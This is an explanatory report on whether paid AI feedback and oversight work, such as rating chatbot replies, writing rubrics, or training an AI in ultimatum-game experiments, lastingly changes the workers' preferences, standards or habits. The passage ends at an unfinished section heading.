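# Whether giving feedback to AI and overseeing it lastingly changes the people who do it

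## The roles, and what would count as a lasting change

Human feedback is the information people give an AI system so that it can learn what to do, such as a label on a photograph, a choice between two answers, or a video of a task done well. Human oversight is the checking, correcting or approving of what the system then produces. AI companies depend on both and pay a large workforce to supply them. Researchers have mostly studied what this work does for the AI, rather than what it does to the worker. A person who spends months marking down flattering answers may go on disliking flattery after the contract ends, or may stop caring about it. The answer also matters for AI training, because companies train many systems toward a *preference target*, the human preferences that the system should satisfy, and usually assume that training doesn't change those preferences.

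In a *feedback role*, a person provides labels, ratings, comparisons or demonstrations for an AI system to learn from. In an *oversight role*, a person checks, corrects or approves what an AI system produces. A *rater*, or annotator, is anyone who supplies labels, ratings or comparisons.

### The work and who does it

Labeling means attaching a description to raw data. For *An AI job boom?*, Yang (2026) interviewed ten data workers in China and Australia. Most did general tasks, such as drawing bounding boxes, the rectangles that mark where an object is in an image, for drones, self-driving cars and vending machines. They normally earn as little as A$6 a day, while specialist tasks, which are rare, can pay people with doctorates or the equivalent A$400 to A$800 an hour. Drawing boxes leaves little room for taste, because the rectangle has to fit the object.

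*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and critique the replies. Part of their job is to make the chatbot less sycophantic, or less prone to tell users what they want to hear. In the simplest form of rating, the rater sees two replies and picks the better one.

Demonstrating means doing a task oneself while someone records it. Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons in a textile factory in southern India, and managers have told her three times to wear a GoPro camera while she does it. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) reports that the footage will help train robots to do her job, which she learned from the reporter. This work is growing fast. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) describes a Chinese garment factory that pays workers an extra 10 yuan an hour to wear head cameras,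 and a plan by the retailer JD.com to collect 10 million hours of such video in two years with the help of up to 600,000 people. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) profiles Memories.ai, a startup that has gig workers film physical work from their own point of view. Kirubakaran's case is an odd one for studying lasting change, because she was repeating motions she had practiced for ten years and, not knowing the footage would train a machine, had no reason to adjust her work for it.

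Checking an AI's work is oversight in the strict sense. Peter Valdes-Dapena, an automotive journalist who lost his job in 2024, spends 20 to 30 hours a week critiquing AI-written news articles, according to The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026). His critiques are also used in training, so he has a feedback role too. An accountant who approves AI-drafted invoices before they go out, and whose corrections nobody collects, has only the oversight role.

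Much of the newer work is writing rubrics, scoring guides that list what a good answer must contain. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) explains that a computer can run code to show whether it works, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write rubrics instead. One of them, a content marketer who uses the pseudonym Katya, joined several hundred people who wrote questions that a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. A rubric writer like Katya puts her own standard into words, whereas a rater often applies somebody else's, so there is no reason to expect the two jobs to have the same after-effects.

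Mercor, the company that hired Katya, pays 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day, or about $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Mercor's rubric writers include consultants, lawyers, bankers and doctors (Fortune, 2025). Cooks and osteopaths also train AI, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reports that experts on such platforms can earn $100 an hour or more for reviewing AI work, evaluating responses or showing how they approach a problem. OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom only review the others' work, according to an internal document Cox obtained (*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, 2026).

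bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the people who take these jobs are corporate professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with a full-time job who want a second income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. They differ from the general public before they rate anything. If experienced raters turn out to be fussier about prose than other people, rating may have made them so, or the companies may have hired writers who were already fussier.

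### How comparisons train a reward model

A *reward model* is a model trained on human ratings to predict which output a person would prefer. It assigns each output a single number, the score r. The standard rule that connects scores to choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since the 1950s:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B))

Here logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose reply A has a score of 2 and reply B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and logistic(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will pick A in about 73 comparisons out of 100. If the scores are equal, it predicts 50.

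In training, engineers start with the raters' choices and adjust the scores until the predicted probabilities fit those choices as well as possible. If raters picked A 73 times out of 100, the best fit puts A's score about 1 point above the other reply's. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would fit as well as any other pair 1 point apart. The company then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score highly.

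The rule treats the 27 choices of B as noise around a stable opinion, so it allows for inconsistent raters but not for raters whose opinion changes. The score r does not vary with time, so fitting one set of scores to a year of comparisons assumes that the raters' preferences stayed fixed all year. Suppose the raters pick A 73 times out of 100 in their first month and only 50 times out of 100 in their sixth, because the work has changed what they like. In the pooled record, A wins 123 of 200 comparisons, or 61.5%, which gives a difference of about 0.47, a figure that is wrong for both months. An engineer with only the pooled record would think the raters were somewhat noisy and would have no sign that they had changed.

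### Five things that might have changed

"The work changed her" can mean that her preferences, beliefs, standards, skills or habits changed. A *preference* is what she would choose between options, given her goals and beliefs. A *belief* is something she takes to be true, including what she expects each option to lead to. A *standard* is the rule or threshold she uses to judge whether something is good, fair or acceptable. A *skill* is something she can do reliably, whether or not she wants to. A *habit* is a response that a familiar situation triggers and that continues even when it no longer serves her goal.

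Suppose a rater, Ana, spends six months marking down chatbot replies that flatter the user. A month after she leaves, her brother shows her two drafts of a job application, and she picks the one that doesn't compliment the employer. She may have come to like plain writing, which would be a new preference. She may like compliments as much as ever but now consider flattery a fault in any letter, which would be a new standard. She may have concluded from her work that compliments make people suspicious, and so believe the plain letter has a better chance. She may always have disliked flattery but have learned to spot subtler forms of it, which would be a new skill. Or she may have rejected the other draft out of habit, before thinking about the employer, because she had marked down flattery hundreds of times a week at work.

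All five Anas pick the same letter, so we can't distinguish them by that choice alone. They differ in what would change their minds. Good evidence that this employer enjoys praise should sway the Ana with the new belief but not the Ana with the habit. Valdes-Dapena is a real example of the skill reading. He told his interviewer that critiquing AI articles had improved his own writing. That is a change outside the task, but the claim rests on his own impression, and he might write better without wanting anything different.

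The distress that some data workers report is another separate matter, because a person can suffer from a job and still make the same choices as before.

### Telling a habit from a choice

Psychologists test for habits using *outcome devaluation*. In the classic version, an experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food. She then devalues the food, by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness, and gives the lever back. No food comes out during the test, so the rat cannot learn anything new from tasting it. A rat that was pressing to get the food should now press less, so one that keeps pressing at the old rate is responding to the lever out of habit, regardless of what it produces.

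*Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (Han, Doya and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical account of why the test should work. In its model, an agent forms a habitual intention, which depends only on what the agent perceives, and a goal-directed one, which also depends on its goal. The agent acts on an average of the two, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance, so the more certain intention counts for more. If the goal-directed intention has a variance of 1 and the habitual one has a variance of 4, the habitual one gets a weight of 0.25 against 1, or 20% of the total. If practice reduces the habitual intention's variance to 0.25, its weight rises to 4 against 1, or 80%. A change of goal alters only the goal-directed intention, so the well-practiced agent changes its behavior only a little. Han and colleagues worked with a simulated robot, and their model offers a way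 to think about habits but no evidence about raters. However, the shift they set out to explain, from goal-directed to habitual action with repetition, is well known in people and animals.

Researchers could test whether raters form a habit by paying people for several weeks to choose the shorter of two answers. After the job ends, they would show the same people pairs of answers on the same screen, and tell them that they will have to assemble a shelf using whichever answer they pick and that the shorter one leaves out a step. Someone who keeps choosing the shorter answer, even though there is no longer any point in doing so, seems to have formed a habit.

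The inference holds only if the old response no longer serves a purpose for that person. Someone who has grown to love brevity for its own sake, or who does not care about the shelf, may pick the short answer deliberately. An experimenter therefore has to check that participants understood the new situation and wanted the shelf to stand. A person who switches at once has shown only that she lacks the habit. She may still have gained a new belief, standard or skill, and these can last just as long as a habit.

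### Four levels of evidence

Studies of people in these roles support claims of very different strength. Ana's case can illustrate each.

| Level | Definition | What it would look like in Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| In-role shift | A difference between how people choose while performing the role and how they would choose without it | She rejects more flattering replies when an AI will learn from her than when she picks replies for her own use |
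| Carry-over | An in-role shift that remains in the same kind of task after the role has ended | She still rejects them when she compares chatbot replies and no AI is learning |
| Transfer | A shift that appears in choices of a different kind, including choices in the person's own life | She picks her brother's plainer letter |
| Durable change | A change still measurable months after the role has ended | The difference is still there half a year later |

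An in-role shift can be entirely strategic. Ana may grade the chatbot harshly because she wants it to turn out honest, and still enjoy a compliment on the way home. The shift alone is therefore no evidence that she has changed, although it does affect what the reward model learns. Transfer and durability are also separate, since a transfer can fade within a week and a carry-over can last for years without extending beyond the task in which it arose. The experiments in which people trained an AI to bargain are the most direct test of these changes, and they are interesting largely because of how far up the table their findings reach.

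### What a convincing study needs

The study must assign people to the role at random. Otherwise, writers who were already fussy when Mercor hired them will look as though the work made them fussy. The people not assigned to the role need a comparison task of equal length, because weeks of reading chatbot replies on a screen might change a person even if no AI learned from her judgments. A good comparison group would read the same replies and do something else with them, such as sorting them by topic.

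Next, the researchers have to take the role away and be careful about what else they remove with it. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that people who do worse once an AI tool is gone may just be missing the tool. The same caution applies to pay and instructions. If a former rater stops marking down flattery, it may only be because she no longer has a guideline telling her to do it.

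Both groups are then measured again after a delay. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues insist that raters should be compared with people who had a different history over the same period, rather than with their own starting scores, because everyone changes with time and practice. Suppose that raters reject 60% of flattering replies a week after the job and the comparison group rejects 40%. Six months later both reject 60%. The gap has closed only because the comparison group changed, but someone who saw only the gap would conclude that the effect on the raters had faded. Such delays are practical. In an experiment by Corbett and Tangen that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues re-examine, a personalized AI dialogue that corrected misconceptions about psychology still beat a neutral one two months later.

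At least one measure should test something outside the task, or the study cannot detect transfer. That measure should not resemble the old work, and it should be given by someone with no visible link to that work, since former raters who recognize the experimenter may give the answers they think she wants.

Finally, researchers should report who dropped out. Suppose that half of 100 raters reject 20% of flattering replies and the other half reject 60%, for an average of 40%. If 25 of the more lenient raters find the work tiresome and quit, the average among those who remain is about 47%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Dropout is a serious concern in the real workforce. Yang found that many labelers leave because the pay is so poor, and Katya's first project stopped two days after she started. People who stay may not do the work, either. Cox spoke to one contractor who had used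 AI to do the job and to another who chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Neither was practicing the judgment whose lasting effects researchers would want to measure, so they need to record what people did in the role as well as how long they held it.

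## People who trained an AI to bargain

Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool, of Washington University in St. Louis, have come closest to running such a study. They randomly assigned people to train an AI or not, then ended the training and had the same people choose again. Treiman got the idea from her own social media feed, according to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. She would swipe quickly past certain videos so the algorithm would show her fewer like them, which meant her swipes no longer reflected what she would otherwise have watched. The experiments put other people in a similar position, with a little money at stake.

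### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, here $10, with a responder. If the responder accepts, both get the proposed amounts. Otherwise, neither gets anything. *Neural mechanisms underlying social conformity in an ultimatum game* reports that proposers offer about 40% of the sum on average and that responders reject about 16% of offers. Responders reject offers of around 20% about half the time, although someone who cared only about money would accept even $1. One prominent explanation is that a low offer makes people angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer.

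Economists often describe such a responder with a formula. If her share is x dollars, and x is no more than 5, then accepting is worth this much to her:

x − α(10 − 2x)

Here 10 − 2x is how much more the proposer gets than the responder, and α is how much the responder minds each dollar of that gap. Rejecting is worth 0. If α = 0.5, an offer of $2 is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 to her, so she rejects it. An offer of $3 is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so she accepts it.

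Suppose she hears that an AI will learn to bargain from her choices, and that rejecting a stingy offer is worth T to her as a lesson for the AI. If T = 1.5, rejecting $3 is worth more to her than accepting it, so she starts rejecting it. When the training ends, T falls to 0 and she should accept $3 again. If she still refuses, α may have risen above 0.75, meaning that she minds unequal splits more than before. Or she may believe that an AI is still learning from her, in which case T never fell. The third possibility, and the only one that is a habit, is that she has stopped weighing the offers and rejects $3 because that is what she did last time.

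### Teaching an AI to make fair offers

For the first experiment in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), the team recruited 217 people online and analyzed the choices of 213. Each person played 24 rounds as the responder, half with an AI proposer and half with another participant proposing. Offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers counted $1 to $3 as unfair and $4 to $6 as fair.

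The researchers told 110 randomly chosen players that their responses would train an AI, and that they would face this AI in a follow-up session within the next few weeks. In every round, these players saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 players, the control group, also knew about the follow-up session but heard nothing about training and saw no webcam. Nobody in the training group knew how the AI would use their choices. The researchers point out that it could have been learning to make fair offers, to keep as much as possible for itself or to leave the players as little as possible. Players who rejected an offer in order to teach the AI fairness were therefore guessing that it would learn fairness from the rejection.

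The training group rejected more unfair offers than the control group (t(196) = 2.62, p = 0.01), while the groups rejected fair offers at similar rates (t(200) = −0.55, p = 0.58). The interaction between training and offer fairness was also significant (F(1, 211) = 8.97, p = 0.003). With groups of this size, a t of 2.62 corresponds to a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations, so the instruction's effect was much smaller than the typical variation among players.

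Rejecting an offer cost players almost nothing. At the end, the researchers drew one of the 24 rounds at random and paid the player 5% of her earnings from it. Turning down $2 therefore meant giving up a 1-in-24 chance of 10 cents, or about 0.4 cents on average. Other experiments have found that people accept unfair offers more often when the stakes are higher, and Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that their players might have put their own earnings first if the sums had been larger.

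The players also had a selfish reason to reject, because the bonus would triple to 15% in the follow-up session, where they expected to face the AI they had trained. Kool told TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, that this first result was "not super surprising", since people often accept a small loss now for a benefit later.

A second experiment, with 339 recruits, removed the selfish motive for some players. In it, 127 people trained an AI that they would face themselves, 107 trained one that only other participants would face, and 101 formed the control group. Those training an AI for strangers rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by about 0.69 standard deviations (t(187) = 4.99, p < 0.001), and so did those training one for themselves, by about 0.62 (t(193) = 4.67, p < 0.001). Both gaps are nearly twice the gap in the first experiment. The researchers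 detected no difference between the two training groups (t(230) = −0.39, p = 0.69). This time both training groups also accepted fewer of the offers the researchers had classed as fair, mainly because they turned down more offers of $4. These players seem to have held the AI to a stricter standard of fairness than the researchers had in mind.

Training an AI for strangers can still be self-interested if trainers expect strangers to return the favor, a possibility Treiman and colleagues raised. A further version of the study makes this less likely. According to TRIADS, the researchers told players that nobody in the study would ever face the AI they trained, and the players still rejected more unfair offers than the control group. The webcam picture, which the control group never saw, may also have made trainers feel watched. GovTech reports that the team removed the picture in a later experiment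 and trainers still gave up money to make the AI fairer.

Players responded similarly to offers from an AI and offers from a person, although most earlier studies had found that people tolerate more unfairness from a computer. The researchers suspect that players reacted differently than they would have in a laboratory because they were at home and saw each partner only as an anonymous icon. Under the rules of the game, a player who rejects another person's low offer in order to train an AI also leaves that person with nothing.

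### The second session

In 2023 the team described the follow-up session mainly as a way to make players care about the AI they were training, and reported no results from it. The results came in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), which reported five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People changed how they played to teach the AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit from it. The researchers then invited the players to do the task again and told them their responses would not train an AI. Those who had trained an AI kept playing as they had while training it.

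GovTech reports that the participants came back after two or three days and that the first session had taken only about five minutes. Kool spoke of "really beautiful, clear patterns of persistence", and the researchers concluded that the new routine "had become habitual". The result counts against the most skeptical explanation of the in-role shift, that trainers perform for the AI and stop when it is gone. If that were right, T in the formula should have fallen to zero with the announcement, and the extra rejections should have stopped.

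### Whether trainers think it through

How to interpret that conclusion depends partly on why the players behaved as they did in the first session. It would be odd for them to continue a deliberate teaching strategy after the teaching ended, but less odd for their behavior to persist if they had simply been reacting to low offers.

In the early experiments, fairness and self-interest mostly favored the same choice, because an AI that makes generous offers benefits anyone who has to respond to it. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) separated the two by changing what the AI would learn. Participants again responded to offers, but this time they were training the AI to respond to offers too, and in a follow-up session it would answer proposals from them or from other participants. Suppose a player who will later propose to the AI is offered $2. If she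 accepts, she earns $2 now and teaches the AI to accept $2, so she can later offer it that amount and keep $8. If she rejects the offer, she loses the $2 and trains a tougher opponent. A player who worked out her earnings would accept. In three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and the researchers concluded that trainers rely more on intuition than on deliberation.

That conclusion assumes that a player who deliberates will try to make money. Someone could also think carefully, decide that an AI ought to stand up to greedy proposers, and reject the $2. Still, the finding fits a caution Kool had already given about the 2024 experiments. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives, and he told WashU that participants may not have felt a strong obligation to make AI more ethical. The experiment may have brought out their natural tendency to reject offers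 that seemed unfair. "They could just be taking the easy way out," he said. If he is right, the training strengthened a familiar reaction that lasted until the second session, rather than teaching players a new routine.

The most recent experiments suggest that some trainers never change how they play. In the first experiment in *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), some participants could decide whether to let their choices train an AI and whether to read how the training would use their data. Most agreed to the training, and most did not read the information. Those who agreed without reading it played much like people who did not know of any training, whereas those who read it rejected more unfair offers. Since reading was optional, the readers may already have cared more about fairness. The second experiment compared short disclosures with detailed ones and found similar reading times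 and similar changes in behavior.

If training an AI doesn't change a person's choices during the training, there is no change to persist afterward. In the 2023 experiments, players saw a reminder in every round, so they were unlikely to forget that their choices were training an AI. A contractor who clicks through the project description and starts rating may be less affected than those players, even if she does the work for much longer.

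### Testing the word "habitual"

The argument from the second session to a habit has four steps:

1. Training an AI made people reject more unfair offers.
2. They went on rejecting more of them after the training had ended.
3. The end of the training took away their reason for the extra rejections.
4. Behavior that continues after its reason has gone is a habit.

There is strong evidence that people change their behavior while they are training the AI. The researchers assigned people at random and found the same effect in several experiments, including some designed to rule out selfishness and the feeling of being watched as explanations.

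The claim that the shift lasted depends partly on who came back, because players could decline the invitation. Some people reject nearly all unfair offers whatever anyone tells them. If these people were more likely to return when they had been in the training group than in the control group, training would seem to have a lasting effect even if it had none. This could happen where trainers expected to face their own AI, because those who had given up money to train it had a reason to come back and benefit from it. To check, one can compare how many people returned from each group, and how those who returned had played in the first session compared with those who didn't.

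The weakest step is the claim that players no longer had a reason to reject low offers in the second session. A rat has only one reason to press its lever, but a player who rejects a low offer may be teaching an AI, punishing a greedy proposer and avoiding a deal she resents, all at once. People reject many low offers in ordinary versions of the game, where nobody mentions AI. The second session removed only the teaching, so a player who had come to resent a $7 to $3 split more than before would have had a good reason to keep rejecting it.

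She also has to believe the announcement. Some of the trainers had expected to face the AI they had trained. If one of them returned and an AI proposer offered her $2, she might have thought it had learned nothing, and then either tried to correct it again or rejected the offer out of disappointment. Either way, she would be acting on a belief about the AI. Players who had trained an AI for strangers would have had less reason to react this way, so researchers could test this explanation by comparing how much of the shift lasted in each group.

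Even if all the reasons had gone, the small amount of practice would count against the habit reading. If the six amounts came up equally often, about 12 of the 24 offers in the 2023 experiments were unfair. If training an AI led a player to reject eight of them instead of six, she practiced the new response only twice. Everyday habits such as regular exercise generally take weeks or months to form, and in Han and colleagues' model, too, two repetitions should have little effect. Rejecting offers also brought no visible reward. The researchers had fixed the mix of offers in advance, so nobody got a better offer by turning down a bad one.

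Kool calls the behavior a habit because it continued "even when it was not called for anymore". That is a fair description of a routine, and five minutes may be enough to establish some kind of routine. A player might decide during the first session to reject anything under $4, then reuse that answer when she returns because working it out again takes effort. A stored answer saves thought, as a habit does, but people can drop it as soon as they have reason to think again. An outcome devaluation test would show whether the players could drop theirs.

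To run that test, the researchers would have to remove every reason for rejecting an offer, including those unrelated to AI. They could bring trainers back to the same screen and tell them that a computer now draws the amounts at random, that nobody else receives any money, and that a rejected $2 is lost. There would be no greedy proposer to punish, no unequal split to resent and no AI to teach. Even trainers who had come to care more about fairness should then take the money, so any who understood the setup, wanted the money and still rejected low amounts would be acting out of habit.

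### Other ways the shift could survive

People tend to repeat their own answers. A player who remembers rejecting $3 on Monday may reject it on Wednesday to stay consistent, and a control player who accepted it on Monday may accept it again for the same reason. If everyone does this, any gap between the groups in the first session will reappear in the second, whatever caused it. Training an AI would then be only one of many ways to produce such a gap. The researchers could test this by adding a group that rejects more unfair offers for an unrelated reason, such as a small payment for each rejection. If that group kept rejecting as many unfair offers after the payments stopped, the carry-over would have little to do with AI.

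Players may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. Someone who reads in every round that her choice will train an AI could easily conclude that the study is about fairness and that good participants stand up for it. When the same game appears a few days later, she may still think so, even though the instructions have changed. Removing the webcam picture addresses the feeling of being watched, but not this belief. In 2023 Treiman and colleagues suggested that online studies may put less pressure on participants to meet researchers' expectations. That helps, but having an apparently unconnected team run the second session would be a better safeguard.

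The most interesting rival explanation is that training an AI changes people's standards. Most people who play the ultimatum game have probably never had to state the smallest offer they would accept. Being responsible for an AI's behavior may lead them to settle on a figure, and once they have settled on $4, they can apply it whether or not an AI is learning. The extra rejections of $4 offers in the second experiment of 2023 fit this explanation, since they suggest that trainers had raised their minimum. Rejection rates can also shift with context. In *Neural correlates of decision making after unfair treatment*, a brain-imaging study, 27 people played a fair block and an unfair block of the game. Those who began with the fair block rejected 35% of offers overall, against 19% for those who began with the unfair one. Nobody in that study trained an AI, and the difference appeared within a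 single experiment, so it is evidence that people's standards can change, but not that the change lasts for days. People can also learn a fairness standard from another player, according to *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*.

A habit of rejecting low offers on a particular screen should affect a player little once she closes the browser, but a standard can apply anywhere. Someone who has decided that 30% is an insult might judge a pay offer or the division of housework the same way. If the carry-over was not a habit, as the reasons above suggest, it may have affected more of the players' lives than a habit would have, though nobody has checked whether it did.

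### How far the evidence goes

On the four levels set out earlier, these experiments firmly establish an in-role shift and report a carry-over lasting two or three days. They provide no evidence of transfer, because the second session was the same game. A simple test of transfer would be to have former trainers play the dictator game, in which one person divides the money and the other has no say. In 2023, Treiman and colleagues listed it among the games in which they did not yet know whether people would train an AI to be fair. The experiments also do not establish durable change, which would have to last months rather than days.

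The task is also quite different from most paid feedback work. The players made choices that affected their own earnings, and the AI would supposedly learn from those choices. They never rated an AI's output or compared two answers, so they were more like Kirubakaran packing aprons with a camera on than a contractor giving flattering answers lower ratings. Unlike Kirubakaran, they knew what the recording was for, and knowing this changed their choices.

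As of late 2026, no other research group seems to have published a replication of the second-session result, and no study appears to have followed former trainers for longer. In June 2026, the publication list of Kool's research group, the CDM Lab, included the 2025 work on intuition and listed *Opting In?* as submitted, but had no later follow-up of people who had once trained an AI. The team's later experiments again found that people reject unfair offers while training an AI, and that some of them reject more than people who are not training one. It is unknown whether those people would still do so six months later.

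## People taught to judge by someone else's standard

Nobody told the bargaining players which offers to refuse, but employers usually give paid raters a guideline, a written set of rules for what counts as a good answer. A rater can *learn* the guideline well enough to predict which answer its author would pick. She can *obey* it by giving that answer when her job requires it. She can also *adopt* it as her own standard, using it when nobody has asked her to.

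People can learn a standard and obey it without adopting it as their own. A vegetarian cook can learn how a restaurant wants its steaks done and send back every overdone one without wanting to eat any of them. Similarly, a rater whose labels match the guideline 98% of the time has learned and obeyed it, but she may think it is silly. Evidence that she has adopted it has to come from choices she makes for herself, without instructions.

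### Choosing for a Teacher, then for oneself

For *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025) recruited 200 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had them play the ultimatum game in three phases.

In the baseline phase, participants responded to 25 offers on their own behalf. Each offer was about 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 cents out of a dollar, and participants rated the fairness of most offers from 1 to 7. They often rejected the low offers but rarely the generous ones.

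In the learning phase, participants responded to 100 offers on behalf of another player, "the Teacher", and their choices no longer affected their own pay. After each choice, the screen showed whether the Teacher would have accepted or rejected the offer. The researchers had scripted two Teachers and assigned each participant to one at random. One mostly rejected offers that gave the Teacher less than the proposer. The other, an egalitarian, mostly rejected all unequal splits, even those that favored the Teacher.

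In the transfer phase, participants again responded for themselves, as they had at baseline. Their responses to generous offers are the most informative, since few people turn down 90 cents because the other player would get only 10, and they gain nothing by doing so.

Participants who had worked for the egalitarian Teacher became more likely to reject generous offers. Their rejection rate rose by 15 percentage points more than the other group's for 90-cent offers (p < 0.001) and by 10 points more for 70-cent offers (p = 0.013). Their fairness ratings for both kinds of offer also fell by about one point on the seven-point scale relative to the other group. The change in behavior was modest. Each person saw only five 90-cent offers in the transfer phase, so a 15-point difference is less than one extra rejection per person.

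Participants might have memorized the Teacher's answer to each kind of offer, or they might have worked out the principle behind the answers. Zhang and colleagues described the principle with a formula like the one for low offers. If an offer gives the Teacher x cents and x is more than 50, accepting it is worth

x − β(x − 50)

where β is how much the Teacher minds each cent above an equal split. Rejecting is worth 0. A Teacher who rejects 70 cents must have a β above 3.5, because 70 − 20β has to be negative. Rejecting 90 cents takes only a β above 2.25, so anyone who rejects 70 cents on principle should reject 90 as well. A participant who has worked this out can answer for the Teacher on 90-cent offers without ever having seen the Teacher respond to one.

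In a second experiment with another 200 people, the researchers therefore gave no feedback on the most extreme offers. Participants with the egalitarian Teacher still became more likely to reject 90-cent offers for themselves, and their increase was 12 percentage points larger than the other group's (p = 0.004), so they had learned something more general than a list of answers. If raters learn in the same way, correcting them on one type of flattering reply could change how they judge types that their guideline does not cover.

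However, both Teachers had firm views, and the study had no comparison group with an indifferent Teacher or no Teacher. The difference between the groups could therefore have arisen partly because the less egalitarian Teacher taught people to accept generous offers. In the assessment published with *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, the journal eLife called the evidence "incomplete" for a related reason, that participants may have felt less guilty about generous offers as time went on. But rejections of generous offers clearly rose in the egalitarian Teacher's group and not in the other, which makes it more likely that the egalitarian Teacher did change people's choices. Measuring how much would require a neutral group.

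Like the bargaining players, participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The risk was greater here because they had just received up to 100 corrections in the same game.

The result is a sign of adoption, but the transfer phase came within minutes of the learning phase, and the researchers did not test anyone again later. On the four levels of evidence, the result lies between carry-over and transfer, since the game was the same but the money was now the participant's own.

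### Picking up someone else's attitude to risk

People can take on another person's preferences even when nobody corrects them. In *Behavioral contagion during learning about another agent's risk-preferences* (Suzuki, Jensen and colleagues, 2016), 24 volunteers chose between a guaranteed $10 and a gamble that could pay more. In other rounds, according to Caltech, they watched a peer make similar choices or earned money by correctly predicting what the peer would choose. The peer was really a computer algorithm. Volunteers never saw how a gamble turned out, so they could not have learned that gambling paid off. They still gambled more for themselves after watching a peer who took risks, and their choices came to resemble the peer's.

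The volunteers made these choices in a brain scanner. Activity in the caudate nucleus, a region deep in the brain, tracked how risky a gamble was, and this response to risk changed along with their choices. The researchers found no such change in how the brain represented a gamble's expected value, the average amount it would pay. This suggests that the volunteers began to weigh risk differently, rather than to expect more money from gambling. These results do not show that the change lasted beyond the session.

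With only 24 volunteers, the study needed repeating. Pan, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity*, ran a similar experiment with 40 people and then repeated it with 61 more, having published their plan for the repeat in advance. They measured each person's attitude to risk by a number α, where a probability p of winning r is worth

p × r^α

to that person. Someone with α = 1 does not care whether she takes 20 yuan for certain or an even chance of 40. With α = 0.68, the value the researchers gave one of the people whom participants observed, the certain 20 is worth about 7.7 and the gamble about 6.1, so she takes the sure money. The other observed person had an α of 1.87 and would gamble.

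Participants' own α moved toward that of the person they watched, and it moved more readily when that person was cautious. Patience showed a similar pattern in *Contagion of Temporal Discounting Value Preferences in Neurotypical and Autistic Adults*. People in both samples became more patient after learning a patient person's choices. In the first sample, they also became more impulsive after learning an impulsive person's choices (p = 0.046), but in the second they did not (p = 0.319). Guidelines that call for caution might therefore have a more lasting effect than guidelines that call for boldness, though this is a guess, since the experiments involved neither guidelines nor AI.

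Pan and colleagues also checked whether participants had merely confused their own choices with their predictions. In the repeat experiment, they asked people after each block which task they had just done, and 99.4% of the answers were correct. The people who predicted the observed person best did not shift noticeably more than the others. If that is right, how well someone learns another person's standard is a poor guide to how far she adopts it. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who predicted no better than chance, which can hide a weak link between learning a standard and adopting it.

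### A definition above every tweet

In these experiments, participants learned a standard by watching somebody use it, but a rater usually reads hers. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, tested how a written definition affects people's answers. They had 56 people judge 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis. They randomly assigned 25 people to see Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the beginning and again above every tweet. The other 31 saw no definition.

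| Question | With definition | Without definition | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tweet hate speech? (yes) | 32.6% | 40.3% | 0.26 |
| Should Twitter ban it? (yes) | 32.6% | 17.6% | 0.01 |
| How offensive is it? (1 to 6) | 3.49 | 3.42 | 0.55 |

People who saw the definition wanted to ban nearly twice as many tweets as people who didn't. Those who saw it also gave the same answer to whether a tweet was hate speech and whether it should be banned in all but 18 of 500 judgments. People who hadn't seen it called 40% of the tweets hate speech but wanted to ban fewer than half that many. Ross and colleagues concluded that people who read the definition had partly aligned their own opinions with it.

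That may be true of some of them, but the definition was itself a prohibition, taken from Twitter's rules and beginning with the words "You may not". Someone who has just decided that a tweet breaks one of Twitter's rules may well answer that Twitter should ban it, out of obedience to the rule or at least to be consistent, even if she would have written a different rule. The groups barely differed on the offensiveness question, which comes closest to asking for a personal reaction. With so few people, the researchers could have missed a small difference, but nothing in the ratings suggests that the tweets had begun to feel worse.

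The definition also did not consistently increase agreement between people. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the questions and groups. Agreement should have risen if all 25 readers had adopted the same standard, so they seem to have interpreted the definition differently.

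Since the definition stayed on the screen throughout, the result is an in-role shift. To test for adoption, the researchers could have contacted both groups a month later and, without mentioning Twitter, asked which reader comments a local newspaper should delete.

### Ten weeks with the same definitions

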